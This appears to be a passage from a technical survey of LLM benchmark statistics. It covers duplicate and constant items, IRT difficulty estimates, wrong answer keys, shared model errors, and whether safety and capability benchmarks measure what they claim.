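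The right similarity threshold depends on the embedding model and the material. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) compared test items with training data and found that 60% to 85% of pairs above 0.8 had the same meaning. *UGMathBench* (2025) chose its thresholds by inspecting each subject, and its algebra threshold of 0.86 reduced 4,663 questions to 583. Many of the deleted questions may have been the same exercise with new numbers, but a threshold that low could also have removed different exercises on the same topic.

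What counts as a duplicate is also disputed. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) instructed a question-writing model not to write two questions that test the same concept or need the same method, even if the numbers and setting differ. This rule increases variety, but testing whether a model can reliably add fractions requires several fraction problems, which are useful as long as success on one doesn't guarantee success on the others.

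Residual correlation uses the grades instead of the text. The analyst fits an IRT model and subtracts each expected grade from the actual one:

$$e_{ij}=X_{ij}-\hat p_{ij}$$

If two items are related, their residuals $e_{ij}$ tend to rise and fall together across models. Yen's Q3, a common statistic, is the correlation between these residuals. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) calculated it for five datasets, using more than 3,400 models for each. The share of pairs with an adjusted correlation above 0.20 ranged from 0.2% for school mathematics to 2.1% for TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The paper attributes these correlations to shared templates or topics and concludes that local independence holds reasonably well.

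Even a small share of related pairs can affect many items. If 2.1% of the pairs in a 600-item dataset were related, each item would be related to an average of 12 or 13 others.

This method also produces many false positives when there are few models. With 60 models, about 6% of unrelated pairs would exceed 0.20 by chance. A dataset of 1,000 items has 499,500 pairs, so about 30,000 would be false positives. Unrelated items can also look connected because models built from the same original share its mistakes, or because a grading rule rejects certain answer formats, such as the two-word routes in bAbI.

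Combining the methods helps because a pair of items with similar text and a high residual correlation is more likely to be a real duplicate. *A Dual-Dimensional LLM Framework for Automated Item Incidental Content Similarity Analysis* (2026) uses residual correlations to check a language model's judgments of similarity.

Audits for faulty questions usually don't find duplicates. *Fantastic Bugs*, by Truong and colleagues, used HELM's records to flag items whose grades correlated poorly with the rest, and experts confirmed flaws in up to 84% of the flagged items, depending on the dataset. An item and its copy correlate almost perfectly with each other, so duplication makes both less likely to be flagged. The reviewers classified flaws as ambiguous wording, wrong answer keys or grading errors, with no category for duplicates.

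### Correcting for overlap

Deleting exact copies is the easiest remedy, but it isn't always clear which copy to delete. If the same question appears under both anatomy and physiology, removing either copy changes that subject's score. *RoBiologyDataChoiceQA* (2025), a set of Romanian biology questions, instead gives all copies of a question a shared label, lets users filter them, and keeps copies from appearing in both the training and test sets. By contrast, TMMLU+ has 136 test items that also appear outside its test set, so a prompt could include a test item and its answer as a worked example.

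Another remedy is to give each group the weight of one item, so each of its $m$ members counts $1/m$. In the invented example, giving K3 and K4 half a point each produces the same item averages as deleting K4. Weighting is better than deletion for reworded versions because it uses all the grades. But it discounts loosely related items too much, since five different questions about one passage usually provide more evidence than a single question.

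**Clustered standard errors** leave the score alone and correct its margin of error. Miller's formula adds a term for every pair of items within a group:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}}^2 = SE^2+\frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{g}\sum_{j}\sum_{k>j}u_{gj}\,u_{gk}$$

Here $SE$ is the ordinary standard error, $n$ is the number of items, and $u_{gj}$ is the model's grade on item $j$ of group $g$ minus its average grade over all items. If a model tends to pass or fail the items in a group together, the added terms are mostly positive and the error grows. Suppose a model passes half of 200 items that consist of 100 identical pairs. The ordinary standard error is 3.5 percentage points, but the clustered standard error is 5 points, the same as for 100 separate items.

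Miller compares two models by applying the same method to the difference between their grades on each question. A passage that is equally hard for both models then has little effect on the margin. The method needs a reasonably large number of groups, and it can't correct a ranking that duplicate items have distorted. *evalci* (2026) provides a Python library for these calculations.

A **testlet model** builds the groups into the ability scale. It adds a term to the Rasch model for how well model $i$ does on group $g$ beyond what its general ability predicts:

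$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}=\theta_i-b_j+\gamma_{ig}$$

The analyst assumes that the values of $\gamma_{ig}$ vary around zero and estimates how widely they vary. If they don't vary, the testlet model is the same as the ordinary Rasch model. If their standard deviation is 0.5 and a test has 20 passages, the standard error of a language model's ability can't fall below about 0.11 ($0.5/\sqrt{20}$), however many questions each passage has. Testlet models suit reading passages, but they require many language models and several items per group. For exact copies, deletion is simpler and works just as well.

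### Repetition by design

A consistency test checks whether a model gives the same answer to different versions of a question. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) alters questions in seven ways, such as rewording them or adding irrelevant text, each at five levels of severity. Rewording and added text leave the right answer unchanged. Deleting the altered versions as duplicates would make it impossible to measure consistency.

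Evaluators should score all versions of a question together. Suppose a model answers two versions of each of 100 questions. It gets both right on 60 questions, one right on 20 and neither right on 20. Its accuracy is 70%, but it answers only 60% of the questions correctly in both versions. The correlation between versions is 0.52, so the 200 answers estimate accuracy about as precisely as 131 independent answers would.

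If HELM's original suite and HELM Lite share items, analysts can use those items to put both suites on one ability scale. If both suites tested a shared item under the same conditions, analysts should merge its two columns in the response matrix into one. If the prompts differed, they should keep the columns separate but assign them to the same group.

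## Items that every model answers alike

Analysts preparing a pool of test results for an IRT model usually remove constant items along with the duplicates. A constant item is one on which every model in the pool received the same grade. In the invented example, all three models pass K1 and fail K6.

In their Rasch study of HELM, Truong and colleagues described this step as removing questions with "identical responses". The study used only ones and zeros, so the phrase means that every model got the same grade on a question. Models that all failed a question may have given the same wrong answer or different ones. When the researchers hid 20% of the grades to test their predictions, they made sure that the remaining grades in each row and column of the response matrix were not all the same.

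Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed items that every model answered alike because they reveal no differences between the models in the pool. This and a check for ungraded answers reduced their eight safety benchmarks from 5,255 items to 5,067. Their reason is correct, but people also use suites to make claims that aren't about those differences.

### Why the difficulty has no finite estimate

Items that every model answers alike cause a technical problem for the Rasch model. Suppose three models with abilities of −1, 0 and 1 all pass an item. The best estimate of the item's difficulty is the value that makes this result most probable.

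| Difficulty | Chance that all three models pass |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.8% |
| −2 | 61.3% |
| −4 | 92.9% |
| −6 | 99.0% |

A lower difficulty always fits better, and no finite value reaches 100%. The equation for the best estimate leads to the same conclusion. It requires the expected number of passes to equal the actual number:

$$\sum_i p_{ij}=\sum_i X_{ij}$$

If all $M$ models pass, the right side is $M$, but the left side is always smaller because each $p_{ij}$ is below 1. The difficulty estimate therefore goes to minus infinity, and for an item that every model fails it goes to plus infinity. A fitting program will still report a number, but that number depends on the program's stopping settings and has no meaning as a difficulty.

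Deleting items that every model passes or every model fails does not change the estimated abilities or the rest of a Rasch fit. As the estimated difficulty of an item that every model passes falls, the expected score on it approaches 1, which is the actual score of every model that answered it. For an item that every model fails, the estimated difficulty rises and the expected score approaches the actual score of 0. Such items therefore add equally to a model's expected and actual totals.

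Discrimination estimates in the two-parameter model (2PL) can grow without limit for a similar reason. Suppose models with abilities of −1 and 0 fail an item, while models with abilities of 1 and 2 pass it. With a difficulty of 0.5, the chance of this pattern is 26% if the item's discrimination is 1, 77% if it is 4 and 99% if it is 10, so a higher discrimination always fits better. Deleting the item would be a poor remedy here, because evaluators want items that separate strong models from weak ones. The Rasch model avoids the problem because it assumes the same discrimination for every item.

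A prior solves both problems. It is an assumption about which values are plausible before anyone looks at the grades. For the difficulty of one item, the analyst might maximise

$$\sum_i\left[X_{ij}\ln p_{ij}+(1-X_{ij})\ln(1-p_{ij})\right]-\frac{b_j^2}{2s^2}$$

The last term penalises extreme difficulties, and $s$ sets how far from zero a difficulty can plausibly lie. For the item that all three models passed, the estimate is −0.93 if $s$ is 1 and −2.53 if $s$ is 3. Both estimates are finite, so the item can stay in the pool. But the grades show only that the item is easy for these models, and how easy it appears depends largely on the prior.

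Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used priors to control their discrimination estimates. They deleted the items that every model answered alike, although the priors would have let them keep them. Land and Bikel limited every difficulty to the range from −2 to 2. Under such a limit, an item that every model passed would receive a difficulty of −2.

### When deletion changes the ranking

If every model has answered every item, deleting constant items can't change the order of the models within a dataset. Let dataset $d$ have $N_d$ items, of which $c_d$ are constant, and let $\bar X'_{id}$ be model $i$'s average after their deletion. The gap between two models becomes

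$$\bar X'_{id}-\bar X'_{kd}=\frac{N_d}{N_d-c_d}\left(\bar X_{id}-\bar X_{kd}\right)$$

Deleting items that every model answers alike widens the gaps between models' scores but does not change which model leads. In the invented example, deleting K1 and K6 from the six knowledge items multiplies every gap by 1.5, so A's lead over B rises from 0.167 to 0.25. The larger lead is not stronger evidence that A is better, because the two models still differ on the same items as before.

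The guarantee does not hold for averages if models answered different items. In the preprint of Truong and colleagues' study, an item could count as constant even if only 30 of the 172 models had answered it. Deleting that item would change the averages of only those 30 models.

Pooling several datasets can also change the order, even when the table has no gaps. The next table shows the effect of deleting K1 and K6 under the three pooling rules.

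| Model | Item average, all items | Without K1 and K6 | Average of dataset averages, all items | Without K1 and K6 | Mean win rate, all items | Without K1 and K6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.333 | 0.375 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.375 | 0.333 | 0.583 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The item average ranks the models in the same order as before because deletion subtracts the same number of passes from every model. The mean win rate stays the same because it depends only on the order of the models within each dataset, which deletion doesn't change. But C loses its lead on the average of dataset averages and ties with B. B was 0.333 ahead of C on knowledge and 0.50 behind on safety. Deletion widens the knowledge gap to 0.50 and doesn't change the safety gap, so the two cancel out. If the analyst also deletes K4, the copy of K3, B leads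 C by 0.583 to 0.50, which reverses their original order.

Deleting constant items therefore gives more influence to datasets that have many of them. Land and Bikel collected 20,986 items from tests in which a model picks the best of several responses or answer options. All the generative models gave the same answer on 1,685 of these items (8%), and most of these answers were correct. A large share of the 1,685 items came from safety tests. The filters for constant and tied items removed 359 of the 1,050 items in one safety subset, but only 2 of 1,285 items from the hardest level of a competition mathematics dataset.

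By the formula above, gaps on that safety subset would grow by about half, while gaps on the mathematics items would hardly change. This does not affect Land and Bikel's method of finding wrong answer keys, which does not use averages over the subsets. But they also list such an average for each model, and anyone who ranks models by it after filtering inadvertently gives differences in safety more weight.

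The guarantee also covers only the models that were in the pool when the analyst chose which items to delete. Suppose a new model passes K2, K3 and K4 but fails the other knowledge items, including K1, which every earlier model passed. On all six items it ties with B at 0.50. Without K1 and K6, it leads B by 0.75 to 0.50, because the filter removed K1, which B passed and the new model failed.

### What deletion removes from a safety claim

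Even if removing the items that every model answers alike leaves the ranking unchanged, the scores no longer describe how the models behaved. Suppose a safety test contains 100 harmful requests. Every model refuses the same 80 and complies with the same 10, and the models differ on the other 10.

| Model | Refusals among the 10 requests that differ | Score on all 100 | Score after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
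| Safer model | 8 | 88% | 80% |
| Less safe model | 4 | 84% | 40% |

After deleting the items that every model answers alike, one model seems to refuse twice as often as the other. That ratio holds for the ten requests selected because the models differed on them, but not for the whole test.

The 80 requests that every model refused show a minimum standard that all of them meet. This may be the most useful result in the table for a regulator who wants to know whether any leading model will answer a certain kind of request. It is also a reason to keep running a saturated dataset, since it makes it easy to spot a new model that answers a request all the others refused. The minimum applies only to the prompts as written, and an attack that weakens safeguards could still change the replies.

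The ten requests that every model answered may be the most serious finding in the evaluation, because a user could get the harmful answers from any of the models, including the one with the highest score. Deleting these requests removes that finding from the final scores.

Adaptive testing can have much the same effect as deleting the items that every model answers alike. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that a small number of items in AIR-Bench 2024, those with high discrimination, provide most of the information about a model of median ability, while the vast majority provide little. A short adaptive test will concentrate on those few. This is sensible for comparing models, but it leaves out most of the requests that nearly all models handle alike, so the evaluator has less direct evidence about the minimum that models have in common.

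### Reading the items that every model fails

A score of zero from every model on an item does not by itself show that the models share a weakness. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), an audit of physics benchmarks, sorts apparent failures into three groups. In a model error, the problem and its reference solution are sound and the model's answer is wrong. In a grader error, the answer is right but the grading program rejects it, for example because it uses an equivalent formula. In a benchmark error, the problem or its solution is defective, for example because it omits an assumption that nobody could infer from the text. Only model errors are evidence that the models lack an ability.

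The usual statistical checks can't show whether an item that every model answers alike is faulty. *Fantastic Bugs* (Truong et al.) describes a grader that accepts "4" but not "4.00". If some models write the decimals and others don't, the grades vary, and a low correlation with the other items may expose the fault. If every model writes the decimals, they all score 0 and the item's correlation with the others is undefined, so someone has to read the question and the answers to find the fault.

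Land and Bikel examined the 27 items that every generative model got wrong. They judged the answer key wrong on 22 and the choice a matter of taste on the other five, so none was just a hard question. On one item, the task was to explain how to make escargot, and the answer marked correct was a one-sentence summary instead of a full recipe. Most of the 27 came from a test designed to pair a short preferred response with a longer, more polished one, and in many cases the preferred response was too short to answer the question. On exams with expert-written keys, a smaller share of the items that every model gets wrong are probably faulty.

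Two recent studies of exam questions still found many defects. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested twelve models on medical questions, and all twelve missed the same 107. In one of the study's three examples, the question refers to a figure missing from the dataset. In another, every model would first assess the patient and call for help, but the answer key says to check the pulse. Two of that question's options are also cut off. In the third, a typographical error garbles the correct option. The study recommends reviewing all 107 questions but does not call them errors, because no independent clinician had checked them.

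*FinExam-10K* (Lin, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 10,198 questions from preparation materials for two financial qualifications. All 17 failed the same 188 questions. Of these, 141 were missing something needed to answer them, such as a table that several questions shared in the original. The other 47 were complete, so they are more likely to reflect a weakness the models share, though their answer keys could still be wrong.

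The dataset has 2,573 incomplete questions, each with three or four options. If 17 models guessed independently on all of them, all 17 would miss only about 3 to 19 of the same questions, so missing information alone does not explain the 141 failures. The models probably filled the gaps in similar ways and arrived at similar wrong answers.

### The same grade and the same answer

Grades of 1 and 0 can't show whether models that failed an item made the same mistake. In Lin and colleagues' study, all 17 models failed the same 188 questions, but they all chose the same wrong option on only 41 of them.

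Someone who uses several models to check one another can notice a possible error when the models give different wrong answers, but not when they all give the same one. In that case, asking another model only makes the mistake look better supported.

The 41 cases are far more than chance would produce. If 17 models choose at random between two wrong options, the chance that they all agree is 1 in 65,536. Lin and colleagues also looked at hard questions with complete information, including those that some models answered correctly. On a typical question, 92% of the wrong answers were the same, compared with about 60% expected from random choice.

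Models may agree on a wrong option because of a common misconception, a tempting distractor, a faulty answer key or the order of the options. The keyed answer was A for 44.7% of the 188 questions, compared with 29.9% of the whole dataset, while the models favoured B. Shuffling the options and asking again would show how many of these shared errors depend on position.

### How item difficulty changes measured agreement

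Researchers use the term monoculture for the tendency of AI models to agree more than one would expect of independent models. The difficulty lies in deciding how much agreement to expect. If two models have accuracies of $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their successes are unrelated, they should receive the same grade on this share of items:

$$p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Two models that are each 75% accurate would be expected to agree on 62.5% of items if all items were equally difficult and the models' errors were independent. If instead half the items are easy and half are hard, each model might independently have a 95% chance of answering an easy item correctly and a 55% chance on a hard one. Both models are still 75% accurate overall, but their expected agreement rises to 70.5%. The extra eight points come entirely from differences in difficulty between items.

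Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested how much this matters on HELM's MMLU results for 72 models and 14,042 questions. To preserve information about which wrong option a model chose, they split each question into four rows, one for each option, and recorded whether the model had rightly chosen or rightly rejected it. They then compared four ways of setting the expected agreement:

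- One earlier method looks only at questions that both models got wrong and assumes that each wrong option is equally likely.
- Another earlier method predicts agreement from the two models' overall accuracies.
- A restricted IRT model gives every item the same difficulty.
- A full IRT model estimates a separate difficulty for each item.

Under the three methods that did not account for item difficulty, most pairs of models agreed much more than expected. Under the full IRT model, this excess agreement shrank sharply, and for some pairs it changed from strongly positive to slightly negative. The results were similar when the researchers used one row per question, and when they repeated the analysis on 451 models and 11,994 questions from MMLU-Pro.

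A second experiment shows why we can't conclude that HELM's models make largely independent errors. Jo and colleagues fitted the full IRT model only to OpenAI's models and found no excess agreement, although these models probably share much of their design and training data. When the researchers added other companies' models to the pool, excess agreement appeared among the OpenAI models, whose answers had not changed.

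In a pool of similar models, many items look either very easy or very hard because the models succeed and fail together. The item response theory (IRT) model then attributes this agreement to the items' difficulty. Models from outside the pool pass some of the "hard" items and fail some of the "easy" ones, which reveals the agreement within the original group that difficulty doesn't explain.

The researchers found the same effect with simple programs that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Forty of one type, called random forests, seemed independent when studied alone. Their similarity became apparent only when the researchers added other types, including 25 artificial models that succeeded at random.

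If every language model fails an item, the item's estimated difficulty can fully account for the shared failure, because the expected grade approaches 0 for every model as that difficulty rises. Keeping the item in the fit therefore provides no more evidence of a common error than deleting it. To find common errors, the analyst has to look at the answers themselves.

Jo and colleagues could not determine whether HELM's models are independent or too similar for the method to reveal their dependence. They favour the second explanation partly because they believe HELM includes only closed models. This argument is weak because their own description of the data mentions open models, and the HELM leaderboard for MMLU includes Mixtral 8x22B. The experiment with OpenAI's models supports the explanation better.

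Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any pattern of agreement. In their data, the excess correlations moved towards zero as they gave each model more separate abilities, up to 64. A better fit therefore doesn't prove that a baseline is right. They recommend deciding in advance which causes of agreement should count as ordinary, testing several reasonable baselines, and investigating any differences in the results.

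### Items that do not improve with stronger models

A different approach is to rank the models from weak to strong and check whether the stronger ones do better on each item. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, developed a method of this kind called BSDProbe and tested it on MMLU and GPQA (multiple choice), GSM8K and MATH (mathematics), and PopQA and TriviaQA (short factual answers).

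They used three groups of six models: one from the Qwen3 family, one from the Qwen2.5 family and one from several families. Within each group, they ranked the models by accuracy on the dataset. Each model answered every item 20 times at a temperature of 0.7. For each item, this gives six success rates, $c_1$ to $c_6$, from the weakest model to the strongest. The researchers then found the closest sequence that never falls:

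$$\min_{0\le z_1\le\cdots\le z_6\le1}\ \sum_{i=1}^{6}(c_i-z_i)^2$$

If $z_6$ equals $z_1$, the fitted line is flat, and it shows no improvement on the item from weak to strong models. On PopQA, 61.93% of items had flat lines in the Qwen3 group, the highest share of the six datasets. The best Qwen3 model answered only 28.3% of PopQA correctly, so many of these items are probably ones that all six models usually fail.

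The fit gives a flat line both when an item's grades are constant and when stronger models do worse on it. Hu and colleagues therefore ran a second check, which flags an item if its success rates fall more than chance would plausibly explain as models get stronger. They set the threshold at 5%, so the check will also flag a few sound items. The table shows the share of items flagged in each group.

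| Dataset | Qwen3 | Qwen2.5 | Several families |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 31.8% | 26.8% | 31.0% |
| GPQA | 56.3% | 48.2% | 57.6% |
| GSM8K | 8.9% | 3.8% | 28.1% |
| MATH | 8.2% | 4.3% | 7.3% |
| PopQA | 20.0% | 20.3% | 27.5% |
| TriviaQA | 25.3% | 25.8% | 37.0% |

A question can fail this check without containing an error, so these rates don't measure how many questions in a dataset are faulty. More than half of GPQA's questions fail in two groups of models, but the weakest models in those groups score 29% and 24% on GPQA, close to the 25% expected from guessing. A weak model that keeps guessing the same option will be right 20 times out of 20 on some questions, and a stronger model that reasons its way to a wrong answer will then appear to do worse. GSM8K's failure rate rises from 3.8% to 28.1% with a different group of models, so the result can depend heavily on which models are tested.

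Adding models matters more than adding repeated answers. Cutting the answers per item from 20 to 15 left the Qwen3 check's verdict unchanged on 90% to 98% of items, depending on the dataset. Cutting the number of models from six to three left it unchanged on 66% to 95%, even though the three included the weakest and strongest models.

Hu and colleagues also used their measurements to choose short tests of 100 items. When they used Qwen3 models both to select the items and to take the test, the short tests separated neighbouring models by 17.9% more on average than the best rival method for each dataset. The tests reproduced the full ranking exactly on five datasets and almost exactly on GSM8K. On PopQA, the gaps between models were about six times as large as on the full dataset. Such tests are useful for ranking models with few items, but like a pool without constant items, they exaggerate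 how much the models differ.

The list of items on which stronger models do worse is the most useful result for checking a dataset. The researchers describe one faulty item from each dataset, and three of these items appear below. Each number is how many of a Qwen3 model's 20 answers the grader accepted. Model sizes are in billions of parameters.

| Item | 0.6 | 1.7 | 4 | 8 | 14 | 32 | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
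| Reports stapled from 8 AM to 11 PM (GSM8K) | 6 | 19 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | The key counts 3 hours instead of 15 |
| Largest cocoa producer in Africa (TriviaQA) | 19 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | The key has Ghana, not Ivory Coast |
| Fallacy of using irrelevant information (MMLU) | 20 | 0 | 20 | 19 | 0 | 1 | Two options name the same fallacy |

All three items have completely flat fitted lines, although their grades vary widely. On the stapling and cocoa questions, the three largest models gave the right answer all 20 times and got no credit. In a pool of only those three models, every model would score zero on both questions, and a routine filter would delete them without anyone noticing the wrong answer keys. In the full group of six, the same filter would keep both questions, and they would raise the weaker models' scores.

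## Whether the scores measure capability and safety

An analyst can remove every duplicate, constant item and wrong answer key from a pool and still not know what the remaining items measure. Correcting the answer about cocoa makes TriviaQA a better list of trivia questions, but does not show that trivia is a good test of a model's knowledge.

### From a higher score to a safer model

Suppose a safety leaderboard gives model A 0.85 and model B 0.80, and the gap is too large to be due to chance. A reader who concludes that A is safer relies on four premises:

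1. The items represent the situations in which the reader cares about safety.
2. The grades are right, so replies marked safe are safe.
3. One attribute of the models drives the grades, and a model with more of it passes more items.
4. That attribute is safety, not something else that helps models pass.

A benchmark score can fail to measure capability or safety for any one of several reasons. A test made up of single requests in English may leave out long conversations, in which a model may comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. The judge may pass a reply that contains dangerous details. If refusing to help with a weapon has little to do with refusing to recite a song, two models can reach the same total while behaving differently. And if reading ability determines every grade, the leaderboard ranks models by reading ability, even if its designers chose and graded the items carefully.

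The claim that A is more capable depends on the same premises, with capability in place of safety. Premises 3 and 4 are about **construct validity**, the extent to which a test measures the attribute, or construct, it is meant to measure.

Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, use a strict definition that the psychologist Denny Borsboom and colleagues proposed in 2004. A test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. Proving that a benchmark of language models meets this definition would be hard, because nobody can increase a model's "safety" without changing anything else. Disproving it can be easier, because showing that no single attribute can account for the pattern of grades is enough, without finding out what causes them.

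### Checking tests against other tests

Researchers can't observe reasoning or harmlessness directly, so they usually check a test of either by comparing its results with those of other tests. A test has **convergent validity** if its results agree closely with those of other tests of the same construct, and **discriminant validity** if they agree less closely with results from tests of different constructs. For example, a new reading test should rank pupils in nearly the same order as existing reading tests, and its ranking should match that of arithmetic tests less closely.

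In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed checking how the testing method affects scores by measuring several constructs, each with several methods, and comparing all the correlations. Suppose researchers test refusal and reasoning, each with both multiple-choice questions and written replies. The two refusal tests should agree more than the two multiple-choice tests do. If the multiple-choice tests agree more, the scores may depend more on how models handle that format than on refusal or reasoning.

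Comparisons of this kind had already raised doubts about well-known benchmarks. *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities* (Burnell et al., 2023) used factor analysis to look for a few hidden variables that could produce the correlations among HELM's test results. According to Desai and colleagues, the analysis linked accuracy on BBQ, the test of social stereotypes, more closely to reasoning than to bias.

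In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues found that many safety benchmarks rank models in much the same order as a general capability score does. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety.

A safety benchmark whose scores correlate with capability may still measure safety. A model has to understand a request to recognize that it is dangerous, so more capable models may be safer in some ways. But a high score on such a benchmark is weak evidence that a company's safety work achieved anything, because a capable model might have scored as well without that work.

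### Agreement among 56 benchmarks

Desai and colleagues made the broadest comparison of this kind, covering 53 models and 56 benchmarks, each a dataset paired with a metric. Seventeen of the benchmarks test capabilities, which the researchers labelled knowledge, reasoning, comprehension or summarisation. The other 39 test safety and are labelled refusal, over-refusal (refusing harmless requests), safety detection, bias, ethics, privacy or unsafe behaviour.

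The researchers took most labels from the way each benchmark's own paper describes its purpose. They had no benchmark of proven validity to use as a standard, so they compared each benchmark with all the others under the same label. They first removed four benchmarks whose rankings conflicted with HELM's, and four more on which the best model led the median model by less than 5% of the possible range. They then calculated the rank correlation between each pair of the remaining 48.

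They also looked at individual grades that were either one or zero. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted the Rasch model once with a single ability for both and once with a separate ability for each, then predicted held-out grades. The table shows how much the separate abilities raised the AUC of the predictions. A figure near zero means one ability predicts the grades about as well as two.

| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC from separate abilities |
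|---|---|
| Both on knowledge | 0.002 |
| Both on reasoning | 0.016 |
| One on knowledge, one on reasoning | 0.011 |
| Any two capability benchmarks with the same label | 0.012 |
| Any two safety benchmarks with the same label | 0.032 |
| Both on refusal | 0.021 |
| Both on over-refusal | 0.010 |
| One on refusal, one on over-refusal | 0.062 |

The capability benchmarks ranked models similarly regardless of which ability they were labelled as testing, except for summarisation. Rankings on a knowledge benchmark and a reasoning benchmark were often as close as rankings on two reasoning benchmarks. In the table, a single ability fits the scores on a knowledge test and a reasoning test slightly better than it fits the scores on two reasoning tests. This is consistent with Truong and colleagues' finding that one ability predicts HELM's grades fairly well.

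Knowledge and reasoning can be different abilities even if models that score higher on one tend to score higher on the other. Among children of different ages, the taller ones tend to have larger vocabularies because both height and vocabulary grow with age. Similarly, companies may improve both knowledge and reasoning each time they train a bigger model. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the effect of general ability and suggest a way to do so in future work. For now, a high score on a "reasoning" benchmark is reasonable evidence that a model is more capable overall, but weak evidence that it is especially good at reasoning.

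Safety benchmarks gave a different result. For refusal, safety detection and bias, the correlations between benchmarks with the same label varied widely and were often near or below zero, so a model that looks unbiased on one bias benchmark may look no better than average on another. The designers may mean different things by "bias", or some of the tests may be poor, and we can't tell which from the correlations. Desai and colleagues do not treat the disagreement as proof of bad design, since safety can depend on the task, the user and the standard of conduct applied. A claim that one model is less biased than another should therefore name the benchmark.

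The safety benchmarks on ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour agreed more with capability benchmarks than with others of their own kind, as Ren and colleagues would have expected. Using separate abilities for an ethics benchmark and a capability benchmark raised the AUC by only 0.012, the same increase as for two capability benchmarks with the same label.

### When caution helps on one test and hurts on another

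Models that did well at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly at answering harmless ones that sound harmful. Designers created over-refusal benchmarks to catch this failure, so the result is some evidence that these benchmarks work.

The gain of 0.062 in the table could come from a single attribute rather than two unrelated ones. In the Rasch model, more ability always raises the chance of passing, so a single ability cannot fit two tests that reward opposite behaviour. If models differed only in how cautious they are, and the refusal test rewarded caution while the over-refusal test penalised it, separate abilities would predict the grades much better than a single ability unless the analyst reversed the grades on one test.

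A total that combines scores for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones can hide differences between models. Suppose a cautious model refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 60% of harmless ones, while a permissive model refuses 60% and answers 95%. Both average 77.5%. A hospital that wants a chatbot for patients and a security firm that wants help analysing malware would probably choose different models, but neither could use the average to decide. A third model that scored 77.5% on both kinds of request would have the same average.

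### What BBQ accuracy measures

Desai and colleagues then tested whether some individual benchmarks have the wrong label. For a benchmark $b$, they calculated

$$R=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{k\in H}|\rho_{bk}|-\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{k\in C}|\rho_{bk}|$$

Here $\rho_{bk}$ is the rank correlation between $b$ and benchmark $k$, $C$ is the set of other benchmarks with $b$'s current label, and $H$ is the set with the rival label. A positive $R$ means that $b$ is more closely related to $H$ than to $C$. The formula ignores the sign of each correlation.

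For BBQ accuracy, with bias as the current label and reasoning as the rival, $R$ was 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). The items suggest why. In one, the passage says only that Maria and John often go to the gym together, the question asks who is strong, and the correct option is that nobody can tell. A model might choose John because of a stereotype about men or because it often fails to recognize that a passage lacks the answer, and accuracy doesn't distinguish between these mistakes.

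The same test gave an $R$ of 0.14 for DecodingTrust-Fair when the rival label was knowledge. In that benchmark, a model uses a person's race, gender, education and other details to predict whether the person earns more than $50,000 a year. The benchmark then compares the predictions for different groups. A model with more knowledge of actual inequality may predict larger gaps and so get a worse fairness score.

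The evidence about BBQ is stronger than the evidence about DecodingTrust-Fair because the hypothesis about BBQ came from Burnell and colleagues' earlier work. Desai and colleagues chose to test DecodingTrust-Fair after seeing in their own data that it correlated with knowledge, so a positive result on the same data was likely. For comparison, they tried three capability labels on OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark. $R$ was between −0.62 and −0.52, which strongly supports the benchmark's existing label.

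The bias benchmarks agree so little with one another that almost any test might agree more with some other group of benchmarks. A positive $R$ therefore shows that BBQ accuracy does not isolate bias, but it doesn't show which of the other bias benchmarks does. This is a serious problem in practice because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model. It is also the main BBQ grade in HELM Safety and one of the five scores that determine the ranking, so a company could move up by making its model better at reasoning about short passages.

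### The influence of the test format

Using Campbell and Fiske's check on the method, Desai and colleagues also found that models ranked more alike on BBQ's gender and race questions than on the gender questions of BBQ and DecodingTrust. If the benchmarks measured gender bias and racial bias as separate constructs, the two sets of gender questions should have produced the more similar rankings.

The researchers also compared benchmarks labelled as tests of reasoning, comprehension or refusal. These used three formats: multiple choice, written answers graded by exact match, and written answers graded by an LLM judge. In a regression predicting agreement between two benchmarks, the coefficient was 0.275 for a shared format and 0.138 for a shared label. When the researchers merged the two formats that didn't use an LLM judge, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for label fell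 to −0.058.

These figures probably exaggerate the effect of format. The refusal benchmarks with written replies all use judges, so format and label overlap, and few benchmarks can separate them. One of these few, SGBench's multiple-choice test of refusal, grouped with multiple-choice tests of other things instead of with the written refusal tests. Choosing the option that describes a proper refusal may mainly require knowing what a model should do, while declining a request in a written reply requires the model to do it.

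Desai and colleagues repeated their analyses separately on 27 models released before October 2024 and 26 released later, and the main findings held in both groups. The findings are therefore unlikely to apply to only one generation of models, but the exact correlations are uncertain because the study covered only 53 models.

### Is there a refusal score in HELM Safety?

A total score can combine several attributes, but one of its parts might still measure only one. Stewart and colleagues looked for such a part in HELM Safety and chose refusal of harmful requests as the best candidate, because companies deliberately train models to refuse and the tendency could plausibly be one real attribute. HELM's designers had not proposed refusal as a construct.

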